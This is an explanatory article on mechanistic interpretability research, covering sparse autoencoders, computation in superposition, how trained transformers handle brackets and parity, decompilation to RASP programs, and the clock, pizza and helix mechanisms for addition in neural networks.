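Here x is an activation vector, and f is a much longer list of numbers. Training makes the reconstruction as close to x as possible while keeping most of f at zero. In some versions, the function σ enforces this sparsity, for instance by keeping only the 50 largest entries. Each column of W_dec is then a candidate direction for one feature. The first equation roughly reverses the compression in the toy model.

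This tool is probably the toy model's most important legacy. The toy also reproduced several facts about real networks. Some neurons respond to one thing while others in the same layer respond to many, and in InceptionV1 the mixing increases in later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. But researchers knew these facts before they built the toy, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The idea that sparse coding would find understandable features in large models could more easily have been wrong, and it turned out to be largely right. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

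Still, a sparse autoencoder describes activations as a sparse sum whether or not the model builds them that way. The description can go wrong when one feature implies another. For example, every passage about collies is also about dogs. Listing "collie" and "dog" separately takes two entries, while a "collie" entry that includes the dog part takes only one, and training penalizes extra entries. The "dog" entry may then stay at zero on passages about collies, a problem called feature absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues list both among the known failures, along with features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

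Curved features cause a different difficulty, because someone who reads a sparse autoencoder's entries one at a time could miss them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that these autoencoders can capture a curved feature in two ways. A small group of entries can together span the whole shape, or many entries can each cover one piece of it. For a circle, the first way might take two entries that mean little separately, and the second might take a dozen that each respond to one arc. Engels and colleagues had to group similar entries before the circle of weekdays appeared.

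The autoencoder also leaves part of the activations unreconstructed. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict this error from the original activations with a linear formula. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, with about 247,000 activation vectors for each test. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the layer and the autoencoder.

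The predictable part of the error shrank as autoencoders got larger, and seems to contain features that the smaller ones had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active entries stayed the same. New sparse autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part did worse and produced features that were harder to understand. When the researchers put reconstructions back into the language model, both parts of the error increased the model's loss in proportion to their size.

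The toy model doesn't easily explain this remainder. If activations were just sparse sums of straight features, a large enough autoencoder should eventually find nearly all of those features. The remainder might come from curved features, from dense signals that are almost always active, or from errors that the autoencoder introduces. Using features from earlier layers reduced it more than searching harder for the best sparse sum did. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a complete list of features would let people say that a model lacks some kind of harmful mechanism, but a list can't support that claim if it still leaves out a constant share of the activations as it grows.

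### Computing with shared neurons

Language models also have to compute new features from the ones they store. For example, they have to respond to "Michael Jordan" differently than to "Michael" or "Jordan" alone. The simplest version of this computation is a logical AND. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a single neuron computes it as ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both are 1. But with 1,000 features, giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons.

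*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) showed that one MLP layer can approximately compute, for every pair of features, whether both are on, by sharing neurons between pairs. Each neuron reads a random selection of features and outputs ReLU(their sum − 1), so it responds when at least two of them are on. To check whether features a and b are both on, the next step averages the neurons that read both. If a and b are on, all of those neurons respond. If a and c are on instead, only the few that also read c respond, and the average stays near zero. As with storage, this works only when few features are on at once.

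Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that, even with such sharing, computing m′ outputs of this kind takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ weights. It also gives an error-free design that comes close to the limit on neurons. For the 499,500 pairs, leaving out constant factors, the limits are roughly 3,000 neurons and 9 million weights. That is far fewer than half a million neurons, but storing features takes far fewer still, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A toy that only stores features therefore makes a layer seem able to do more than it can.

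Networks with hand-set weights show that computing in superposition is possible. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the question of when training finds such circuits as separate. Elhage and colleagues had some early evidence that training does find them. They trained a network to output the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. An absolute value normally takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). As the features became sparser, more neurons served several features at once. However, *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that the computation in such toy models is close to trivial. Their hidden layer is also narrower than their input, so it is hard to tell whether they compute in superposition or only compress their input.

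### A toy that only seemed to compute in superposition

In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced what looked like a better example. Their network had 50 neurons and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features, with inputs between −1 and 1. The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the ReLU term for the other 50. Ignoring a ReLU gives an average error of 1/6 when its feature is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and treated all the features alike. It appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, although Braun and colleagues suspected this might not be quite the same as computing in superposition.

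Bhagat, Heimersheim and colleagues, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), traced the low loss to a side effect of how the network was wired. It stored each feature along a random direction in 1,000 dimensions. Random directions are only nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons to the output, and since the directions overlapped, each output picked up a little of the other 99 features. The correct answers contained no such leaks, so the neurons had to cancel them as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, their target was

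yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where the mixing matrix M holds the corrections for the leaks.

Surprisingly, the extra work made a low loss easier to reach. When 100 features share 50 neurons, each output inevitably contains traces of the wrong features, and normally all of these count as error. Here the target also contained traces of other features, and training could apparently match the network's traces to those.

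Several tests support this account. The network's advantage over the obvious solution grew with the size of the mixing matrix, up to a point, and vanished without the matrix. When the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, the loss rose at once to the level of the obvious solution or above, which makes it unlikely that the network had learned a genuine shared computation. The neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 or so strongest directions of the mixing matrix, and weights built from that matrix without any training also beat the obvious solution. The researchers have not fully worked out what the trained network does, which is why the title includes "probably".

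This mistake shows that researchers can misidentify a toy model's mechanism even when they have all its weights and data. The low loss and evenly treated features had seemed to be evidence for one mechanism, but another could produce both.

The same network can compute in superposition if it is trained differently. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, which also removed the leaks, and penalized the fourth power of each error instead of its square. Suppose a network can make errors of either 1 and 0 on two features or 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ordinary training favors getting one feature right and the other wrong. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the new penalty favors the smaller error on both. Their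 network learned all 100 features about equally well. It encoded each feature in five to seven neurons, and its output weights decoded the features by approximately inverting the input weights. A description using these codes and only three other numbers recovered most of the performance.

Whether this toy computes in superposition depends on the exponent in its loss. Language models train on a different loss, so neither version shows whether they compute in superposition. Disturbing their activations gives more direct evidence. When features share neurons, they leave small errors that would build up from layer to layer unless something removed them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by the same two researchers that found signs of feature-specific error correction in large language models. Error correction would also fit the regions around each weekday where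 small pushes had little effect, though Gupta and colleagues caution that the cause of such regions is not yet understood.

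## Do transformers trained on a simple task learn the textbook algorithm?

We can know how a network stores features without knowing the steps it uses to process them. For a few simple tasks, researchers can write a correct transformer by hand and compare a trained one with it. Trained transformers usually do well at matching brackets but not at parity, two of the most studied of these tasks.

### Matching brackets with two layers

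A Dyck language consists of strings of properly nested brackets. With round and square brackets, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top one, which must be of the same type. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack.

A transformer has no stack, but Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that two layers are enough to work out which brackets may come next if the nesting depth is limited. They consider this limit reasonable because clauses in natural sentences rarely nest more than three deep. The first layer attends to all earlier tokens and computes each token's depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer uses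 these depths to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open.

In the string "[ ( [ ]", the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The current depth is 2, so the next bracket to close is the most recent opening bracket at depth 2, which is "(". The next token can therefore be ")" or a new opening bracket, but not "]".

The same paper gives another exact solution, which has one more layer than the maximum nesting depth and heads that each attend to a single position. Each layer matches the innermost remaining pairs, which later layers ignore, so "[([])]" takes three rounds. Hand-written transformers alone therefore provide more than one algorithm that a trained model might have learned.

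### Accurate models with other attention patterns

Before this proof, *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) had reported that trained transformers attend to the correct earlier bracket. Together, the two results suggested that training finds something like the two-layer solution.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers trained on bracket matching usually don't learn the textbook algorithm, at least not in a form visible in their attention. The study trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most lacked the expected attention pattern in the second layer. Models that differed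 only in their random starting weights could attend to quite different positions. In one such pair, trained on incomplete strings, one model attended more to the current position and the other more to the beginning of the string.

To measure this, the researchers trained models from 40 random starts and added up the squared differences between their attention patterns on a string of 16 brackets. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one. Randomly generated attention patterns had an average difference of 2.85, so the trained models' patterns differed almost as much as random ones. The difference fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only the type and depth of each bracket. Even then, most of the patterns did not single out the last open bracket.

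### Why evenly spread attention can be enough

The second layer can spread its attention evenly over the whole string and still work if matched brackets cancel each other out, although this seems to mix up the information that the model needs to keep apart.

Give each combination of bracket type and depth its own slot in the vector. An opening bracket contributes +1 to its slot, and the closing bracket that matches it contributes −1 to the same slot. For "[ ( [ ]", the contributions are:

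| Token | "[" at depth 1 | "(" at depth 2 | "[" at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| [ | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ] | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Attention computes an average, not a sum, so with a start marker the result is 1/5, 1/5 and 0. Layer normalization then scales these numbers back up. The MLP layer only has to find the deepest nonzero slot, which again gives "(". If ")" comes next, it cancels the second slot, and "[" becomes the last open bracket.

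The attention can be uneven. If an opening bracket gets twice as much attention as its partner, the partner can contribute −2 instead of −1. But this works only if the ratio is the same at every closing bracket from which the head attends, because what a bracket contributes doesn't depend on which later bracket the head is attending from. Wen and colleagues call this requirement the balance condition. They prove that, under minor assumptions, a two-layer model whose first layer passes on only type and depth must satisfy it to make the best possible predictions on strings of every length. If each matched pair left a remainder of 0.01, for example, the remainders could add up to 10 after 1,000 pairs and outweigh the 1 from a bracket that is still open.

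Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, and most do not resemble a stack. When the researchers fixed the attention to be completely even and trained the rest of the model, it reached more than 99% accuracy.

The even-attention solution and the one by Yao and colleagues both compute depth and then identify the last open bracket. The attention head picks out the bracket in Yao and colleagues' solution, while the MLP layer does so in the even-attention solution. Someone who looked only at the attention might conclude that the even-attention model does not use the structure of the string.

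### What a single component can't settle

One can also make the opposite mistake and read meaning into an attention pattern that does nothing useful. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy strings of brackets, and it reached more than 90% accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. This pattern explains little about how the model copies, because the token it needs is already in the residual stream at the current position and no head has to fetch it.

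Inspecting a single weight matrix can also fail to reveal what a transformer does. Wen and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a good approximation of any given smaller transformer, which one can uncover by setting some of the weights to zero. Because the large network has many spare layers, one can pick any weight matrix in it and uncover two transformers that do different things but share that matrix. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but it doesn't show that the matrices in ordinary trained networks are uninformative. Wen and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out understanding a model through its circuits, which connect many components.

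The 97% accuracy also overstated how good these models were. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, roughly 16 times as long as those in training, so they had not learned a fully correct method. A training penalty that encouraged balance improved their results on long strings. Among models trained on complete strings, those further from balance tended to do worse on long ones. Models trained on incomplete strings showed no such correlation, although the penalty still helped them. Balance is therefore necessary for a perfect model, but it is not a reliable way to rank imperfect ones.

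### Parity is easy to write and hard to learn

Parity asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote a transformer that answers correctly for strings of any length. It has two layers and works as follows:

1. A head in the first layer attends evenly to all positions, which gives the share of 1s, k/n. Here k is the number of 1s, and n is the number of bits plus one for an extra token at position 0, where the model gives its answer.
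2. The first MLP layer marks the position whose number equals k.
3. The second layer has one head that favors odd positions and one that favors even positions. The difference between their outputs shows whether the mark is at an odd or an even position.

The string "1 0 1" contains two 1s, so the mark goes on position 2, and the answer is "even". Chiang and Cholak ran this network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another exact solution, which uses three layers.

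But the network is hardly ever confident. For strings with an odd number of bits, the score behind its answer is always within 2/n² of zero. When the correct answer is "odd", the network therefore gives it a probability of at most 0.53 for three bits and 0.50005 for 99 bits. Hahn had proved in 2020 that something like this must happen under certain assumptions about the architecture, because changing one symbol then changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Chiang and Cholak got around this with layer normalization, which can magnify a tiny score to any size. But practical implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and with that constant, confidence still falls as strings get longer.

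However, Chiang and Cholak found that transformers could not learn parity through training. In *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute this to the task's sensitivity, since flipping any single bit changes the right answer. They proved that transformers whose output depends on so many parts of the input occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights, where slightly different weights no longer compute the same function. Gradient descent moves through this space in small steps and tends to end up at less sensitive functions.

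The hand-written network shows how fragile such a solution can be. Its MLP layer marks position k by combining three numbers with the weights 1, −2 and 1. If the first weight were 1.01, small errors from all the earlier positions would add up. For strings with an odd number of bits, the network would output "even" whenever there were more than 201 ones.

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers to report whether the first bit of a string is 1. These models could have difficulty with strings longer than those in training, because a head's attention spreads over more positions. A head that gives the first bit 90% of its attention among 20 positions gives it only about 15% among 1,000, if the matching scores stay the same. Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length fixed this and also helped translation models with longer sentences. Compiled transformers mostly avoid the problem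 because a compiler like Tracr makes the scores so large that the extra positions hardly matter.

### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

The bracket and parity studies compare trained models with solutions people had already devised. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, instead starts from the trained model and turns all of it into a program. The program is written in a variant of RASP, the language that Tracr compiles. This variant lets attention be divided in any proportions, not only according to yes-or-no tests.

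The first step rewrites the transformer as a program without simplifying it. The program starts with the tokens and their positions, and has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the attention heads. Each head becomes a set of select and aggregate operations, and each MLP layer becomes an elementwise operation. The program's numbers come from multiplying the model's weight matrices along each route, which usually gives tables whose rows and columns stand for particular tokens or positions. These tables are much easier to read than the unlabeled dimensions of the residual stream.

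The drawback is that the programs can get very long, because the number of routes multiplies with every layer. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model with four heads became a 56-line program, while a four-layer model with four heads per layer became a program of more than 16 million lines.

In the second step, an algorithm prunes the program by replacing parts of it with constants and keeping only the parts that affect the output. It works on groups of lines first to avoid writing out all 16 million. It then tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to the previous position". Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to equivalent three-line programs. They average the tokens over the whole string to get each character's frequency, use these frequencies as scores, and choose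 the character with the highest score.

The rewriting is exact only if layer normalization divides by a constant. Normally it divides by the vector's spread, so every route affects all the others. Huang and colleagues use a constant instead, which lets them treat each route separately. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models up to the size of GPT-2 XL to run this way with little loss of performance. For their own small models, Huang and colleagues tested whether the change altered the answers.

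The researchers count a program as recovered if it gives the same answer as the model on at least 90% of inputs. If an answer has several tokens, all of them must match. The program has to reproduce the model's errors as well as its correct answers. The researchers describe the threshold as a matter of common sense. A program can meet it while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten, and those inputs could all be of one kind. On average, the recovered programs matched the model on 95% of inputs.

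This is better evidence about the mechanism than the same score from a separately trained, simplified copy would be, because most of the program comes from the model's own weights. But the program replaces the pruned parts and the normalization with constants, and the researchers refitted some of the MLP layers, so it doesn't match the model exactly. The process also isn't fully automatic. The library supplied only 34% of the select operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the final programs, and people had to interpret many of the others from their numbers.

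### Which models yield a short program

Huang and colleagues tried this on 28 tasks. Eleven were algorithmic, such as sorting and copying, and 17 were formal languages, in which the model has to say which symbols may come next. They trained small GPT-2-style models with one to four layers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the model that did best on the longer inputs. They counted a task as generalizing if some model got at least 90% of the longest inputs right.

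| Tasks | Number of tasks | Short program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, model generalizes to longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, model does not | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, model generalizes to longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, model does not | 3 | 0 |

The method recovered a program for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a model generalized, and for none of the other six, which included parity. The best parity model got 93.9% of strings right at the training lengths, but only 63.2% at lengths of 101 to 150, where guessing would get about half. This agrees with the earlier ALTA experiments, in which trained transformers failed on strings with more 1s than they had seen in training.

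The pattern supports a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues (2024) that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. A rule like "choose the most frequent character" doesn't depend on length, so a model that follows it should still work at 51 tokens, while one that relies on a collection of special cases would probably fail.

Some of the link could come from the method, which required a program to match the model on lengths up to 150. A model that fails on long inputs may behave on them in ways that no short program would reproduce. To check this, the researchers required a match only at the training lengths for six models that were almost perfect at those lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. Three of the models became decompilable. The other three did not, so their computation seems to have been complicated even on inputs they handled well.

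For all five formal languages where a model generalized but no program emerged, the method failed at the same step, when the researchers replaced the spread in layer normalization with a constant. This may reflect the limits of the method more than the absence of a simple algorithm. The method recovered programs for matching one type of bracket with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, but not 3, and it would be strange if only depth 3 required a different kind of computation. The method's limits are a less convincing explanation for another of the five languages, which requires the model to remember the most recent symbol of a certain kind. Theory suggests that this language has no short program of the relevant type, yet the model got every test string right. Huang and colleagues suggest that their random test strings may not have been difficult enough. If so, good results on longer inputs don't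 prove that a model has learned a correct algorithm.

The link between generalizing and yielding a program is also looser among individual models. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks with a generalizing model, the researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds. When the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighboring tokens repeats, all ten generalized but only seven yielded programs. When the task was to find the majority bit in three interleaved strings, none of the ten generalized, but two yielded programs.

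Models trained from different seeds often learned similar programs but implemented them in different parts of the network. The ten models that found the most frequent character had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten gave the same program.

Training also affected whether the researchers could recover a program from a model. One model learned to copy strings without repeated tokens. At a late checkpoint, it had 99.9% accuracy at the training lengths and 81% at the longest lengths, but they could not recover a program from it. They did recover one from the finished model, which had 99.1% accuracy at the longest lengths. The model therefore reached high accuracy at the training lengths before this method could detect a readable algorithm.

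### Counting instead of keeping a stack

The recovered programs are often simple, but not always the ones a programmer would choose. The program for brackets with a maximum depth of 4 has no stack. It attends evenly to the whole string to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers, then applies three rules. A closing bracket may come next if opening brackets outnumber closing brackets so far, the string may end if the numbers are equal, and an opening bracket may come next if the difference is less than four times the number of start markers. There is only one start marker, so the last rule requires the depth to be below 4.

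The trained model also sorts differently from the program that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr, which finds each token's place by counting the smaller tokens. The trained model writes out the sorted list one number at a time, and at each step it attends most to the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Much of this difference may arise because the two models produce their output in different ways, but someone who used the compiled program as a guide to the trained model would have looked for the wrong algorithm.

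Differences in method help reconcile the bracket results. Wen and colleagues looked for the attention pattern of one hand-written solution and mostly didn't find it. Huang and colleagues accepted any short program and found one with even attention, a kind of solution Wen and colleagues had proved possible. Huang and colleagues also chose the models that did best on longer inputs, whereas the models in the earlier study did poorly on long strings and might not have yielded programs. For parity, an exact solution exists on paper, but training doesn't find it, so the trained models contain no such program to recover.

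With one type of bracket, a model only has to count, but with two types it also has to remember which type is open. The models of Wen and colleagues appeared to remember the type in many different ways. Huang and colleagues did not include a language with several bracket types, so it is unclear whether models that generalize well on such a language would share the same short program.

It is even less clear how far this applies to large language models. The models that Huang and colleagues decompiled had at most four layers, did one task each, and used GPT-2's position encoding, which most current models have replaced. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because its training text is so varied. They find it plausible that one contains short programs for particular tasks, since the program they recovered for copying strings without repeated tokens has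 the same form as the induction heads in real language models. They have not tested this. A language model could also learn a task like bracket matching only as well as its training text requires, and results from the small models show that a transformer can be 97% accurate at that point without a method that works on longer strings.

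## How do trained networks add numbers, compared with the clock algorithm?

The studies of brackets and parity compared small trained networks with algorithms people had written. Researchers studied addition in small networks first, then in large language models, which learned to add from ordinary text. The best-known account of how the small networks add is the clock algorithm, which turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

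### Adding by rotation

In modular addition, counting starts again from zero at a number called the modulus. With a modulus of 13, 9 + 7 makes 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, to add with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

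From the weights and activations, they concluded that the network adds a and b in four steps:

1. It represents each number as an angle by storing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

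   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

To work out 9 + 7 with a modulus of 13 and a frequency of 1, we divide the circle into 13 steps of 27.7°. This puts 9 at 249.2° and 7 at 193.8°. Their cosines are −0.355 and −0.971, and their sines are −0.935 and −0.239. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.12 and a sine of 0.99 for the sum, which is an angle of 83.1°. This is three steps around the circle, so the answer is 3. The table shows the score of every possible answer at this frequency and at a frequency of 5, where each step is five times as large.

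| Answer c | Score, frequency 1 | Score, frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0 or 6 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 7 or 12 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 8 or 11 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 9 or 10 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

With frequency 1 alone, 3 scores only 0.11 higher than 2 and 4. Frequency 5 places 2 and 4 far from 3 on the circle, so with both frequencies combined, 3 leads the next-best answers by 1.31.

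The network trained to add modulo 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the formula left out had been making predictions slightly worse. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Few accounts of a trained network have evidence this strong. The circuit formed before the jump in accuracy, which came when weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

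### The pizza alternative

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which weights every position equally whatever the numbers are. The networks with constant attention also placed the numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of adding the angles.

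In the example, the point halfway between 9 and 7 is at 221.5°. Doubling that angle gives 443.1°, which is the same direction as 83.1°, so the midpoint contains enough information to find the answer. But its distance from the center depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and this affects the scores:

clock score = cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For 9 + 7 at frequency 1, the extra factor is 0.89, so the scores hardly change. But 11 + 5 also makes 16, and 11 and 5 are almost opposite on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the center. The factor is 0.12, and the correct answer leads by only about 0.01. A clock network would give both sums the same scores. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm because the midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices of the circle. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are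 easy to compute with ReLUs, whereas the clock has to multiply values from one number by values from the other.

Both algorithms give the right answers when several circles work together, so telling them apart required other tests. One test measured how much the score of the correct answer depended on a−b, on a scale from 0 (it depends only on a−b) to 1 (it doesn't depend on a−b at all). The result was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

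They also measured how small changes to the vectors for a and b affected the scores. A pizza network averages the vectors before doing anything else, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. In a clock network, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, because the network multiplies them. The effects of changing a's vector and changing b's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the other network.

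Finally, they kept only one circle at a time in the network with constant attention. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, the network was 32.8% accurate, and it failed on pairs of numbers at particular distances from each other. With three circles it was 91.4% accurate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

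As the researchers varied the width of the networks and the strength of their attention, the algorithm switched abruptly between clock and pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used no circles. So finding numbers arranged on a circle inside a network is not enough to show that it uses the clock algorithm.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a number's remainders for a few smaller moduli can identify it uniquely. Suppose the modulus is 15, and the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. The first remainder narrows the answer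 to 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14, and the second narrows it to 3, 8 or 13, so the answer must be 8.

A prime modulus such as 13, 59 or 113 can't be split into smaller moduli, but a network can do something similar with groups of numbers that are close together on a circle. In the table above, frequency 1 favors 2, 3 and 4, while frequency 5 favors 3, 8 and 11, so only 3 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets and the overall method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The clock and the pizza both combine such groups but compute the groups differently.

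They tested this on transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers. Nearly every first-layer neuron followed a wave of a single frequency, and the networks usually stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves. In deeper transformers, some later neurons needed a more complicated formula. The researchers also proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones, and the number that trained networks used grew at about this rate. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks favored frequencies that gave exact groups.

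So whether these networks learn one algorithm or several depends on the level of description. The shared description helps predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use for a new modulus. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The shared description is easier to satisfy because it doesn't specify how a network computes the groups. McCracken and colleagues don't dispute the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured but don't count them as differences in the algorithm.

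McCracken and colleagues do not know why some networks learn far fewer frequencies than others. A one-layer MLP network that receives each number as a one-hot code learns every possible frequency, and the number of these is about half the modulus. With another layer or trainable input vectors, it learns far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how particular frequencies emerge in two-layer networks by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favor some frequencies.

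### Fast and slow waves in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found similar waves in GPT-2-XL, even though ordinary addition doesn't start again from zero and so wouldn't seem to need circles. They had trained this 48-layer language model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.7% of new sums correctly.

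They looked at how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every number from 0 to 520, then broke this pattern down into waves. Slow waves, with long periods, favor all the numbers near the right answer. Fast waves, mainly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favor numbers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, a wave with a period of 2 favors even numbers and one with a period of 10 favors numbers ending in 8. Together with the slow waves, they single out 108. The researchers then filtered slow or fast waves out of the output of the attention heads, the MLP layers, or both:

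| Filtered output | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

With slow waves removed from the MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right but was often off by 10, 50 or 100. With fast waves removed from the attention heads, its errors were smaller than 6.

A GPT-2-XL model that learned addition from random starting weights had no fast waves. It was 94.4% accurate, and its answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2, trained in the same way, reached only 54%. When the researchers gave the smaller model fixed number vectors from the model pretrained on text, it reached 100% in all five runs. So the fast waves came from learning to predict text, whereas the networks of Nanda and colleagues learned their circles from the addition task alone.

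The evidence about larger models is less direct. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added incorrectly, their answers were always off by a multiple of 10. This would make sense if separate mechanisms produced the last digit and the approximate size of the answer, but it would also make sense if the models added digit by digit, as people do on paper, and sometimes forgot to carry a 1.

### A helix and an unexplained step

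Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without any extra training. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

The vectors for these numbers lie roughly on a generalized helix. An ordinary helix, like a spring, goes around a circle while moving along a line. This one combines a line with four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so nine values describe each number. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the helix version of the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector for the right number and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix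 therefore contains most of what GPT-J uses to represent a number for addition. It worked less well when the task was to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation, and a standard statistical summary of the vectors did better on those tasks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced addition through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0:

- A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token, the equals sign.
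- The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, with help from a few heads.
- The MLP layers from 19 to 27 and a few more heads turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

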